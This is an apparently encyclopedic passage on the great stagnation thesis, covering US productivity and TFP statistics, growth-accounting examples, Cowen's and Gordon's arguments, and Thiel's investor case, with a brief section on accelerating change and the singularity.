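# The Great Stagnation Thesis and the Idea of Accelerating Change

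## Productivity growth and the idea of accelerating change

The great stagnation thesis is the claim that innovation, and with it productivity growth, has slowed since about 1970. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon and the investor Peter Thiel argued for it in the 2010s, mostly about the United States. Over the same years, some futurists and technologists, the best known being the inventor Ray Kurzweil, thought that technological progress was speeding up, and that machines able to do research would one day make it too fast for people to follow.

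"Stagnation" here means that progress has slowed, not that it has stopped. The Roots of Progress' *Technological stagnation*, written by a former sceptic of the thesis, compares progress since the mid-1900s with progress from the late 1800s to the mid-1900s. A new cancer drug therefore doesn't refute the thesis. The dispute is about the rate of progress, and the measures of it that economists trust most come from productivity statistics.

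### Output per hour, and what remains

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The usual US figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), this sector produced about 76 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025. The bureau divides an index of the sector's inflation-adjusted output by an index of the hours worked by everyone in it, including the self-employed and unpaid family workers.

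An economy can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more in each hour. For small changes, output growth is roughly the growth of hours plus the growth of productivity, as *Industry growth patterns* (2025), an article in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, explains. In 2019, for example, output rose by 2.7 percent and hours by 0.8 percent, so productivity grew by 1.9 percent, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*.

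Labour productivity has a drawback as a gauge of innovation. A digger with a bigger excavator moves more earth per hour even if nobody has invented anything. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. The standard growth-accounting equation is

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

where $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and hours, $\alpha$ is capital's share of total costs, and $g_A$ is TFP growth. Subtracting $g_L$ from both sides gives the version for labour productivity:

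$$g_Y - g_L = g_A + \alpha\,(g_K - g_L)$$

In words, output per hour grows because of TFP and because each hour of work has more capital behind it.

In a hypothetical economy, output grows by 3 percent a year, hours worked by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and capital's share of income is one third. Labour productivity grows by 3 − 1 = 2 percent. Capital per hour grows by 3 percent and contributes a third of that, or 1 percentage point, to labour productivity growth. The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). If capital grew by 7 percent instead, with output and hours unchanged, labour productivity would still grow by 2 percent, but capital per hour would account for all of it and TFP growth would be zero. An economy that is innovating and one that is only adding capital can therefore have the same labour productivity growth.

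TFP has its own weakness, because it is calculated as a remainder rather than observed. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025), a briefing for US legislators, warns that any error in measuring capital or labour therefore becomes an error in TFP. In the first version of the example, suppose that the statisticians had missed some investment and capital had really grown by 5.5 percent. True TFP growth would then be half a percent, half of the published figure. Such errors are hard to avoid, because the bureau has to estimate supervisors' hours and the services that ageing equipment still provides. Economists commonly read TFP as a sign of innovation, but it is a rough one, partly because it also reflects things other than technology, such as economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. Better schooling, by contrast, raises labour productivity but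 not TFP, because the bureau counts an educated or experienced worker as more labour.

### What compounding does

The differences at stake look trivial: a percentage point or so a year. They are not, because each year's growth builds on the last. A quantity growing at rate $g$ doubles in $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ years. At 1 percent a year that is about 70 years, at 2 percent 35, at 3 percent a little over 23. Over a 70-year life, then, living standards double at 1 percent, quadruple at 2 percent and rise almost eightfold at 3 percent. (This treats living standards as growing in step with output per hour, which is fair over long periods so long as hours per person and the division of income don't shift much.)

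Changes in productivity growth also matter over shorter periods. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, Chad Syverson, a productivity economist at the University of Chicago, calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year for a decade would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher than otherwise. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), he conservatively estimated that US GDP would have been about $3 trillion larger, or $9,200 per person, if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004.

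### Three curves that people call exponential

In everyday speech "exponential" means "fast", but in mathematics it means growth at a constant percentage rate, however low. An economy that grows by 1 percent every year is growing exponentially. Writers on technology use the word for growth at a constant, falling or rising rate, and these lead to very different futures.

Each case in the table below starts at 100 and initially grows by 2 percent a year. In the slowing case, the quantity gains 2 units every year, so its percentage growth rate falls as the total grows. In the steady case, the rate stays at 2 percent. In the rising case, the growth rate is proportional to the quantity, so the rate doubles when the quantity doubles.

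| Years elapsed | Slowing rate | Steady rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 25 | 150 | 164 | 200 |
| 40 | 180 | 221 | 500 |
| 50 | 200 | 269 | no finite value |

After ten years the columns are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After forty years, the third column is growing by 10 percent a year and the first by about 1.1 percent. The third follows the formula $100/(1-0.02t)$, whose denominator reaches zero in year 50. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the rule has to fail before then, but we can't tell from the formula when or how.

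Steady, falling and rising growth rates are easy to tell apart on a graph with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. A steady rate appears as a straight line, a falling rate bends the line downwards, and a rising rate bends it upwards. On an ordinary scale, steady growth also curves upwards, so readers can easily mistake it for acceleration.

One explanation the Congressional Research Service lists for the slowdown is that innovation has only ever added to productivity as in the first column, so a falling growth rate should be expected and needs no special cause. Single technologies tend to follow a fourth shape, the S-curve, which starts slowly, expands rapidly and then levels off. Early on, an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential. Because each technology's growth levels off, steady growth in the whole economy needs new technologies to take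 over as the old ones mature.

### The American record, 1947 to 2019

Syverson's 2016 figures cover the post-war record in four periods. The last row gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' current figure for the business cycle that ended in late 2019, which overlaps his fourth period. The doubling times are calculated from the rates.

| Period | Labour productivity growth, percent a year | Years to double at that rate | Source |
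|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7 | 26 | Syverson |
| 1974–1994 | 1.6 | 44 | Syverson |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8 | 25 | Syverson |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3 | 54 | Syverson |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 47 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Output per hour of work in the United States doubled between 1947 and 1973. Annual growth then fell by more than a percentage point and stayed low for two decades. Had the earlier pace continued through 1994, output per hour would have been about a quarter higher by the end of that year. In an older, more detailed breakdown by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with data to 2008, growth fell abruptly and then changed little, averaging 1.2 percent a year in 1973–79, 1.4 percent in 1979–90 and 1.5 percent in 1990–95.

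Productivity growth revived to 2.5 percent a year in 1995–2000 in the same series. It rose to 3.0 percent in 2000–05, despite the collapse of internet shares in 2000, then fell to 1.7 percent in 2005–08. That last period includes only the first year of the Great Recession, so it is hard to attribute all of the second slowdown to the recession.

Computers played a large part in both turns. *Industry growth patterns* reports that productivity in the manufacture of computers and peripheral equipment grew by 27.0 percent a year between 1990 and 2007, but by only 0.7 percent a year between 2007 and 2024. Among wholesalers of commercial equipment, who sold many of those computers, annual growth fell from 16.8 to 3.0 percent, and among software publishers it fell from 11.2 to 2.8 percent. But among mobile-phone carriers, it rose from 11.4 to 12.6 percent.

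Growth accounting helps to separate a slowdown in productivity from a slowdown in everything else. The Congressional Research Service reproduces the official breakdown for the private business sector:

| Business cycle | Output growth, percent a year | From capital, points | From labour, points | From TFP, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 4.00 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.80 | 1.18 | 0.25 | 1.24 |
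| 2007–2019 | 2.10 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Output growth fell twice, for different reasons. The first fall, after 2000, came mainly from labour, whose contribution shrank by more than a percentage point while that of TFP rose slightly. Judging innovation by GDP growth alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that it had slowed. In the second fall, after 2007, labour's contribution recovered, but TFP's fell by more than half. TFP's contribution dropped by 0.68 percentage points, compared with a drop of 0.70 points in output growth. This second fall fits the pattern expected under the great stagnation thesis.

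The size of the slowdown depends on how the record is divided. When the record is split at 2000, as the Congressional Research Service also does, labour productivity growth falls only slightly, from 2.2 percent a year in 1950–1999 to 2.0 percent in 2000–2024. The first period combines the post-war boom with the weak 1970s and 1980s, while the second includes much of the revival and extends past 2019. TFP growth falls more even with this split, from 1.4 to 0.9 percent. The assessment also depends on which period is treated as normal. On one reading, growth after 2005 returned to its pace in the 1970s and 1980s, and the computer boom was the exception. Gordon's TFP series covers a longer period, starting well before 1947.

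Productivity growth in a single year is very weak evidence about technological change. In the bureau's 2019 release, growth was 0.3 percent in 2016 and 1.9 percent in 2019, with no comparable change in the technology people were using. Revisions are a smaller problem for this period. In early 2020 the bureau estimated average growth for 2007–2019 at 1.4 percent, a tenth of a percentage point below its present figure.

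### Accelerating change and the curves of computing

Accelerating change is the claim that the rate of technological progress rises over time, as in the last column of the table of growth patterns. The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can describe the behavior of that column's formula in year 50, but most people who apply it to technology do not mean that anything becomes infinite. An intelligence explosion is one proposed route to such a point, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at a rising rate. These claims are separable, since progress could accelerate for a long time through ordinary human effort, and AI systems could improve their successors without the rate rising if each improvement were harder to find than the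 last.

People who expect acceleration mostly start from computing power. For decades the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 41 percent a year, and no national productivity series has come near that rate. Strictly, this is steady exponential growth, because the doubling time is constant. Kurzweil goes further with his "law of accelerating returns", in which the doubling time itself shrinks.

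The productivity curves cited by stagnation theorists and the technology curves cited as evidence of accelerating change can both be accurate. An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked, the weighting Syverson uses in his 2026 essay. Suppose productivity grows by 27 percent a year in an industry with 2 percent of the hours, as it did in computer manufacturing before 2007, and by 1 percent in the rest of the economy. The fast industry contributes 0.54 percentage points and the rest 0.98, so national productivity grows by about 1.5 percent, which happens to be the rate for 2007–2019. If the fast industry then sheds workers, as computer manufacturing also did, its share of hours falls and national growth drops towards 1 percent, however much chips improve.

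The two sides therefore disagree about the future as well as the past. Stagnation theorists look at the 98 percent and see no reason why faster chips should transform construction or medicine when decades of faster chips have not. Believers in the singularity expect computing to take over the work of invention itself. If that happened, the slow industries would no longer depend on human researchers for their improvements.

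## The economists' case: Cowen and Gordon

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published *The Great Stagnation* in January 2011 as a $4 electronic book of about 15,000 words. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University followed with a paper in 2012 and a long history, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, in 2016. Both argue that the United States grew quickly for a century by taking one-time opportunities. They differ over what those opportunities were and how soon new ones will appear.

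### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

Cowen calls the easy sources of growth "low-hanging fruit". The three main ones are free land, the inventions of roughly 1880 to 1940, and clever children who had little schooling. He adds two lesser ones, cheap fossil fuels and the strength of the American constitution, and says the United States may still have two of the five. The book's publicity, which the economics website Econlib (2011) reproduced, also mentions immigrant labour.

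Land is the weakest of these. Settlers could raise their output by farming unused ground. But a writer for the US magazine Mother Jones pointed out that Europe ran out of spare land long ago and still grew well for two centuries, while Brazil had plenty of land and until recently grew poorly.

Cowen's argument about schooling holds up better, even with critics of the book such as the economist David Henderson (2011). By Cowen's figures, 6.4 percent of Americans of high-school age graduated in 1900 and 80 percent in the late 1960s, after which the share fell to about 74 percent. That decline may not have lasted, since Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, cites later data that put the 2010 rate slightly above the 1970 rate. Even so, the rise from 6 percent to 80 percent can't be repeated. Gordon also cites an estimate that rising educational attainment added about 0.35 percentage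 points a year to productivity growth between 1890 and 1970.

Cowen compared the technological changes of his grandmother's lifetime with those of his own. Her generation saw the arrival of electric power, refrigeration, modern transport and sanitation. He thought the equipment of daily life had changed little in his lifetime, apart from the personal computer and the smartphone.

Cowen's main statistical evidence is that growth in median family income, the income of the family in the middle of the distribution, slowed sharply after 1973. He calculated that if it had kept growing at its earlier post-war pace, the median family would have had an income of over $90,000 a year by the time he wrote. For comparison, Gordon puts median household income, which also counts people living alone, at $52,100 in 2012, lower than in 1998 after adjusting for inflation.

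In his full review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Henderson objected that GDP per head kept growing at a healthy rate after 1973. If exhausted land and stale technology were the explanation, average income should have slowed along with the median. Gordon's data partly resolve this objection, because output per head also depends on how many hours people work. Gordon found that output per hour grew by only 1.38 percent a year between 1972 and 1996, but hours per head grew by 0.57 percent, largely because women moved into paid work. Output per head therefore grew by 1.95 percent, almost as fast as in 1891–1972, which hid the slowdown in productivity. Henderson is still right that the median is a poor measure of innovation, because it also falls behind when more of the growth goes to the rich.

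Cowen accepted that computing had made real gains during the productivity revival of 1996–2004, but doubted that the rest of the recorded growth was worth as much as it looked. Finance made up about 8 percent of GDP, and he thought much of its apparent output had little value. Health care made up 17 percent and education 6 percent, and in both he saw more spending with little improvement in results. Statisticians also value government services at what they cost, so a government that spends more on the same service appears to produce more.

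Cowen described the internet as wonderful for curious people but disappointing as a source of income. Earlier technologies had brought "a big and predictable stream of revenue growth across most of the economy". Most online services were free, and the largest internet companies employed a few thousand people each. His claim was about incomes and jobs, so the pleasure people get from a free encyclopedia doesn't refute it. Whether official statistics should count that pleasure is a separate dispute.

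The book's subtitle includes a forecast that America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better". Cowen expected India and China to add to the world's innovators and customers, and the internet to connect scattered scientists. He also saw growing agreement on school reform. His main recommendation was to raise the social status of scientists. He gave no date for the recovery, which makes the forecast hard to test.

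### Gordon's three industrial revolutions

Gordon's argument starts much further back. In *Is US economic growth over?*, Gordon (2012) notes that British income per head grew by about 0.2 percent a year in the four centuries before 1700. Growth picked up after 1750 and peaked in the mid-twentieth century, by which time the United States had overtaken Britain. It has slowed since. Gordon suggested that growth, which economists had treated as a process that continues forever, might be a single episode, 250 years long so far.

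Gordon divides economic growth since 1750 into three industrial revolutions. The first, whose main inventions date from 1750 to 1830, produced the steam engine, cotton spinning and the railway. The second, from 1870 to 1900, produced electric power, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing. The third began around 1960 with commercial computers and culminated in the internet boom of the late 1990s.

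In Gordon's account, each revolution consists of a few basic inventions and a long run of improvements that gradually use up their potential. Electric light led to lifts, power tools, household appliances and air conditioning, and the car led to suburbs, supermarkets and the interstate highways. The second revolution's improvements took about a century and were largely complete by 1970. He thought all that remained was work such as adding ring roads to the highway network.

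He then compared this timing with the growth of labour productivity in the whole economy, including government. Productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year in 1891–1972, 1.4 percent in 1972–96, 2.5 percent in 1996–2004 and 1.3 percent in 2004–12. He attributed the fast growth before 1972 to the second revolution, the slowdown in 1972–96 to its exhaustion, and the faster growth in 1996–2004 to the third revolution.

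Computers had been replacing clerks since the 1960s, yet they did not noticeably lift the growth figures for 1972–96. Gordon, borrowing an argument from the economist Daniel Sichel, says they were too small a part of the nation's equipment to have much effect on the total. Growth in those years would have been even slower without them.

He also estimated how much of the lost growth computing had restored. An hour of work in 2012 produced about $53.90 in 2005 prices. It would have produced about $49.60 if the trend of 1972–96 had continued, and about $83.20 if the trend of 1948–72 had. The internet revival therefore closed roughly 13 percent of the gap between the two trends. This assumes that the post-war rate was sustainable, which is part of what people dispute.

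### Inventions that can happen only once

Many of the second revolution's improvements had a natural end point. Passengers travelled at the speed of a horse or a sailing ship until about 1830 and at 550 miles an hour by 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Airliners have since become slightly slower to save fuel. Indoor temperatures, which used to swing between freezing and stifling, became comfortable all year round. The population went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban.

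Gordon later reduced such cases to two rules: nothing can exceed 100 percent of itself, and some quantities cannot fall below zero. Once nearly every urban home has electricity and a sewer connection, no later decade can repeat the gain from connecting them. His most important example of the second rule is the difference between indoor temperatures in winter and summer, which heating and air conditioning cut almost to zero. Infant mortality is another example. In a 2016 article for the International Monetary Fund, Gordon put it at 22 percent in 1890 and under 1 percent after 1950.

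The 2012 paper contains a thought experiment on the same theme, in which Gordon asked audiences to choose between two options. The first let them keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop that could reach Amazon, but nothing newer. The second gave them everything invented in the following decade, including Facebook and the iPad, but they would have to carry water into the house and waste out of it, and walk to an outhouse at three in the morning. Audiences usually laughed, because nearly everyone preferred the first. According to an 1886 survey that Gordon cites, the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tonnes of water.

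The comparison is somewhat lopsided. It sets ten years of gadgets against an improvement that took four decades to install in urban America, from about 1890 to 1930. It also concerns well-being rather than productivity. Gordon says that GDP largely omits the benefits of clean water and indoor toilets, so their value can't explain why measured productivity grew quickly before 1970. The comparison does support his broader claim that the earlier inventions changed people's lives more.

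### The special century

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon calls the years from 1870 to 1970 the "special century". According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review, the book's main argument is that that period's innovations had deeper and wider effects than those of any other industrial revolution. The book's statistical case rests on TFP, which Gordon considers the best available measure of innovation. The last column below is calculated from his rates.

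| Period | TFP growth, percent a year | Share of the 1920–1970 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 | 100% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 | 30% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 | 54% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 | 21% |

Even in the computer boom, TFP grew at little more than half its earlier rate. Its growth over the three later periods, weighted by length, averages 0.64 percent a year. This agrees with the "one-third" of the earlier rate that *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article* (Gordon 2016) gives for the years since 1970.

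That fraction makes the slowdown look larger than it does in labour productivity. According to Gordon's article for the IMF, labour productivity grew by 2.82 percent a year in 1920–70 and 1.62 percent in 1970–2014, so the later rate was 57 percent of the earlier one. Annual growth in both measures fell by about 1.2 percentage points. Education and additional capital contributed similar amounts in each period, so almost all of the decline was in TFP growth, which started from a lower rate and therefore fell by a larger proportion.

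Splitting off capital in this way may also be misleading. In his 2014 paper, Gordon quotes the economist Evsey Domar, who said that without technical change, investment would mean "piling wooden plows on top of wooden plows". If firms buy new machines mainly because someone has invented better ones, some of the growth credited to capital is due to innovation.

The exact TFP rates depend on the data and the dates. In a talk covered by the financial news site MarketWatch, Gordon gave 2.03 percent for 1920–70 and 1.69 percent for 1999–2004, before a fall to 0.61 percent. Starting the boom in 1999 instead of 1994 makes it look much stronger. The mid-century peak is more certain. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2016), in an article also called *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, agreed that TFP growth was highest in the second and third quarters of the twentieth century, but he was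 not persuaded by Gordon's claim that the Second World War caused a "great leap forward."

In the first half of the special century, the great inventions added little to measured productivity for several decades. By the IMF article's estimates, TFP grew almost three times as fast in 1920–70 as in 1890–1920 or since 1970. Gordon attributes the delay to how long the inventions took to spread. Factories mostly converted to electric power between 1915 and 1929, and the number of motor vehicles rose from almost none in 1900 to 89 for every 100 households in 1929. A defender of computing could argue that it also needs time, but Gordon replies that the third revolution spread faster and that offices and shops had mostly converted by about 2005.

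### The six headwinds

The second half of the 2012 argument has little to do with inventions. Gordon listed six "headwinds", forces that would hold back American living standards whatever inventors did:

- Baby boomers are retiring, so each resident works fewer hours on average.
- Educational attainment has levelled off.
- Inequality is rising, so most people's incomes grow more slowly than the average.
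- Globalisation exposes middle-income workers to cheaper labour abroad.
- Energy taxes and environmental rules leave households less to spend.
- Households and the government must eventually repay their debts.

He then subtracted an amount for each headwind from a starting growth rate, and called this an "exercise in subtraction". He reworked it in 2014 with a different starting rate and four headwinds. The table shows both versions. The final growth rate is for the bottom 99 percent of the income distribution, measured by consumption in the 2012 version and by disposable income in the 2014 version.

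| Item | What it reduces | 2012: points subtracted | 2012: growth left, percent | 2014: points subtracted | 2014: growth left, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | – | – | 1.8 | – | 2.0 |
| Demography | Hours worked per head | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Education | Output per hour | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Inequality | Income growth of the bottom 99 percent | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
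| Globalisation | Middle-level jobs and pay | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | 1.0 |
| Energy and environment | Income left after energy costs | 0.2 | 0.5 | – | 1.0 |
| Debt | Income after taxes and benefits | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Slower innovation | Output per hour | – | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Gordon's 2012 exercise starts from the 1.8 percent growth rate of 1987–2007, though summaries often describe it as a fall from 1.9 percent to below 0.5 percent. Those figures come from the abstract of the working-paper edition, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), where 1.9 percent is the average growth of GDP per head between 1860 and 2007.

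Some of the subtractions have better support than others. The education figure comes from work by the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson and his collaborators, and the retirement of the baby boomers can be predicted from their ages. Gordon called the debt figure "admittedly arbitrary" in 2014. He had also picked the end point of 0.2 percent for its "shock value", because it matched British growth before 1700, and said any number below 1 percent would have made his point.

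Inequality, the largest headwind, looks smaller in later data. Gordon originally put its effect at half a percentage point a year, based on tax records in which average household income grew by 1.3 percent a year between 1993 and 2008 but the income of the bottom 99 percent grew by only 0.75 percent. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, used newer estimates that cover all national income and account for taxes and benefits. In these estimates, income growth for the bottom 90 percent has been 0.25 points a year below the average since 2000.

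### What depends on slower innovation

Gordon's 2012 paper subtracts nothing for slower innovation, although its subtitle includes the phrase "faltering innovation." He assumed for the sake of argument that innovation would continue at its 1987–2007 pace, which includes the internet boom. But growth in that period was already slower than at mid-century, so his starting rate reflected part of the slowdown. In 2014 he started from the 1891–2007 average, which includes the decades of faster growth, so he had to subtract the slowdown separately.

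The 2014 version therefore separates the two claims more clearly. Of the 1.8 points he subtracts, 1.2 come from headwinds and 0.6 from innovation. The great stagnation thesis depends only on the 0.6 points from innovation. Even without the four headwinds, growth would fall from 2.0 to 1.4 percent. If innovation recovered fully but the headwinds remained, growth for the bottom 99 percent would be 0.8 percent, and they might still feel that they were living through a stagnation.

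Gordon also gives separate forecasts for the next 25 to 40 years. He expects output per hour to grow by 1.3 percent a year and output per head by 0.9 percent. He expects the income of the bottom 99 percent to grow by 0.4 percent a year before taxes and benefits, and by 0.2 percent after them. Only the 1.3 percent figure is a productivity forecast. Gordon gets it by subtracting 0.27 points for education from the 1972–2012 average of 1.59 percent, and he assumes no further decline in innovation. Newspaper readers in 2012 mostly heard about the 0.2 percent figure, which depends least on technology.

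Productivity growth also slowed outside the United States, which America's colleges and income distribution can't explain. Gordon reports that labour productivity growth in Western Europe fell from 4.76 percent a year in 1950–70 to 0.55 percent in 2006–16. In Japan and the four richest of its East Asian neighbours taken together, it fell from 6.71 to 1.45 percent. These falls overstate any slowdown in innovation, however, because both regions were at first rebuilding after the war and adopting American methods, and growth from those sources had to end.

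### Where Cowen and Gordon disagree

Cowen and Gordon both think that the gains from the great inventions of the late nineteenth century were largely exhausted by the early 1970s. Cowen treats this as one of several sources of growth that had run out, along with land and talented people who lacked schooling. Gordon considers it the main cause of the productivity slowdown and gives land no role. Cowen thinks the easy gains from schooling have already been made, while Gordon counts schooling among the headwinds that will slow future growth. Cowen's evidence from median income also combines the effects of slower growth and rising inequality, whereas Gordon subtracts the effect of inequality separately.

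Cowen and Gordon disagree more about how long the stagnation will last. Cowen expects a plateau, then more growth once science finds new things to exploit, and in 2013 he published a sequel about how the economy would recover. Gordon's forecast covers up to 40 years. In 2012 he also sketched a path, which he called a fantasy, in which growth falls to 0.2 percent by 2100. Productivity data up to 2011 could not settle the disagreement, because a pause and a permanent slowdown look the same until the pause ends.

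### The objection that nobody can foresee inventions

Gordon's list of once-only improvements shows that certain gains can't recur, but it doesn't rule out new ones. Nobody in 1870 expected antibiotics, and a careful economist of that year might have concluded that the steam engine and the telegraph had exhausted the possibilities.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, as Gordon summarises him, argued that discoveries depend on instruments and that nobody can predict what a new instrument will reveal. Pasteur could not have arrived at the germ theory of disease without the improved microscope lenses of the 1820s. Scientists now have DNA sequencers, powerful computers and instant search, so Mokyr expected more discoveries, though he could not say which.

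Gordon knew that people could underestimate new inventions, and his 2012 paper quotes an 1876 Western Union memo dismissing the telephone. In his 2014 paper, which also challenged the technological optimists, he replied that people had often foreseen inventions well in advance. In 1863 Jules Verne imagined a Paris of 1960 with petrol-driven cars and elevated trains. In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted air conditioning, ready-cooked meals, pictures sent by wire and the replacement of horses by cars, though it also predicted strawberries the size of baseballs. The New York World's Fair of 1939–40 displayed television, superhighways and a kitchen much like those of the 1950s.

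These examples are less reassuring than Gordon suggests. He chose them knowing which predictions had come true, and many extended technologies that engineers were already working on. He admits that the World's Fair contained no hint of the computer, so a forecaster there would have missed his entire third industrial revolution.

Gordon's better defence is that his forecast doesn't require a list of future inventions. He assumes that the next 40 years will resemble the last 40, which included the spread of computers. If nobody can foresee inventions, optimists can't count on them either, and past growth is the only guide. But the forecast then depends on which period one picks. Output per hour grew by 1.59 percent a year after 1972 and by 2.36 percent a year in the eight decades before. Gordon prefers the recent figure because he believes the earlier inventions were exceptional.

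In 2018 Gordon addressed Mokyr's claim that technology could soon change life as much as it had in the 150 years since the Civil War. Productivity grew by about 2 percent a year over that period. Gordon calculated that fitting the same change into 50 years would require growth of 6 percent a year, more than twice the rate of the best half-century on record. That is a strong answer to Mokyr, but Gordon's own forecast could be wrong even if growth stays far below 6 percent. If U.S. productivity growth returned to its 1920–70 rate of 2.8 percent a year, it would be more than double the rate he predicted.

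## The investors' case: Thiel and Founders Fund

Peter Thiel came to the subject as an investor. He co-founded the payments company PayPal, made the first outside investment in Facebook and runs Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. Such firms buy stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will become enormous. In 2011 Founders Fund published a manifesto by Bruce Gibney, *What happened to the future?* That October, Thiel published an essay, *The End of the Future*, in the conservative magazine National Review.

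The manifesto is best known for the complaint "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to the maximum length of a Twitter message at the time. *No Death no taxes*, a New Yorker profile of Thiel, gives the complaint as the manifesto's opening line. The rest of the manifesto is less critical of the internet. Gibney thought that calling the internet exhausted was like saying electricity had no uses left after the light bulb. He mainly objected to what venture capitalists had funded since the late 1990s, which he summed up as "features, widgets, irrelevances".

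### Atoms and bits

Both texts compare what people expected in the 1950s and 1960s with what they got, one industry at a time. In energy, Thiel pointed out that oil cost more in 2011, adjusted for inflation, than in the crisis of 1979–80. Nuclear power, which in 1954 was expected to make electricity too cheap to meter, had lost out to environmentalism and fears about weapons. But the price of oil is a poor measure of technology, because it also depends on demand and politics. A few years later it fell from over $100 a barrel to about $50, after companies had invested some $450 billion in fracking, which frees oil by cracking the rock around it. Thiel told Cowen in a public conversation, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, that the fall had surprised him, though he doubted that fracking could be profitable at the new price.

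His evidence on transport is stronger. Travel speeds rose for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to jets, and then fell in 2003 when the supersonic Concorde retired. Gibney added that putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $19,000, hardly less than in the 1960s.

*Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, by Dan Wang, collects Thiel's figures on medicine and farming. American men's life expectancy rose by 4.7 years between 1970 and 1990 and by 3.8 years between 1990 and 2010. Thiel also said that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, was approving a third as many "patents" as 20 years earlier. He presumably meant new drugs, since the FDA doesn't grant patents. Grain yields grew by 126 percent from 1950 to 1980, but only 47 percent over the next three decades.

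Growth in grain yields slowed much less in absolute terms than in percentage terms. From a starting level of 100, yields reached 226 in 1980 and about 332 by 2011, a gain of 126 units in the first period and 106 in the second. The annual growth rate more than halved, from about 2.8 to 1.3 percent, but the extra grain per hectare shrank by only a sixth. Thiel was right that the rate fell, and feeding a growing population depends on the rate. But adding a nearly constant amount to a rising total lowers the growth rate, so the decline doesn't need a cultural or political explanation.

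Computing is the exception to stagnation in both texts. Thiel later described the pattern as stagnation "in the world of atoms, not bits". But Gibney found it hard to see the effect of faster chips in productivity statistics, and suspected that software was lagging behind hardware. Thiel thought computing itself had slowed. In his opening statement at a 2013 debate, published by the technology news site Vator, he said that US employment in information technology had doubled in the 1990s but had grown by only 17 percent since 2000. Employment is an odd measure of innovation, though, because a labour-saving technology can advance while its industry cuts jobs.

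### From flat incomes to slow progress

A list of disappointments can't establish the overall rate of progress, since another writer could list successes. Thiel also argued that sciences such as nanotechnology and superstring theory each take half a lifetime to master, so nobody can compare progress across all of them, and outsiders can't tell whether the specialists are exaggerating. He therefore looked for indirect evidence in economic data.

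Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* quotes the key passage from Thiel's essay. Thiel reasoned that scientific and technological progress should make people richer, so if they have gained little, there has perhaps been little progress. He allowed that "other factors" could offset the gains from technology, so the inference depends on the assumption that they didn't. Thiel suggested one such offset when he wrote that progress in computers and failure in energy had roughly cancelled out.

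In Wang's collection, Thiel says that average American incomes rose by 350 percent after inflation between 1932 and 1972, but by 22 percent between 1972 and 2012. Annual growth therefore fell from about 3.8 percent to 0.5 percent. In a 2012 debate he said that wages had risen sixfold in the earlier period, which would be 4.6 percent a year. Starting in 1932, near the bottom of the Great Depression, makes the first period look better because some of the growth was recovery.

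The second figure is also weaker evidence about technology than it seems. At Gordon's rate of 1.59 percent a year, output per hour rose by about 88 percent between 1972 and 2012, four times as much as Thiel's measure of income did. Most of that difference must be due to something other than slow innovation. *Peter Thiel's Failed Futurism* (2020), a blog post by someone who had argued the point with Thiel, attributes flat wages to globalisation and rising inequality.

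The productivity slowdown remains after this correction. At Gordon's rate for 1920–70, output per hour would have tripled in 40 years. Reason's article prefers total factor productivity as a test. It cites research showing that this measure grew 1.9 percent a year in the 1960s, between 0.9 and 1.3 percent a year in each of the next three decades, and 0.7 percent a year in the 2000s. So Thiel was probably right that progress had slowed, but income figures make the slowdown look much larger than it was.

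### A slowdown that people chose

Thiel often avoided explaining the slowdown because he thought arguments about causes distracted people from the problem. When pressed, he usually began with regulation. In *Transcript* (Barnett, 2012), he told an audience that the government had "outlawed technology." He said that the FDA's requirements brought the cost of a new drug to $1.3 billion, noise rules grounded supersonic jets, and nobody could build nuclear plants. He argued that talented people went into computing and finance because those fields were still open to them. He told Cowen that a software company could start with about $100,000.

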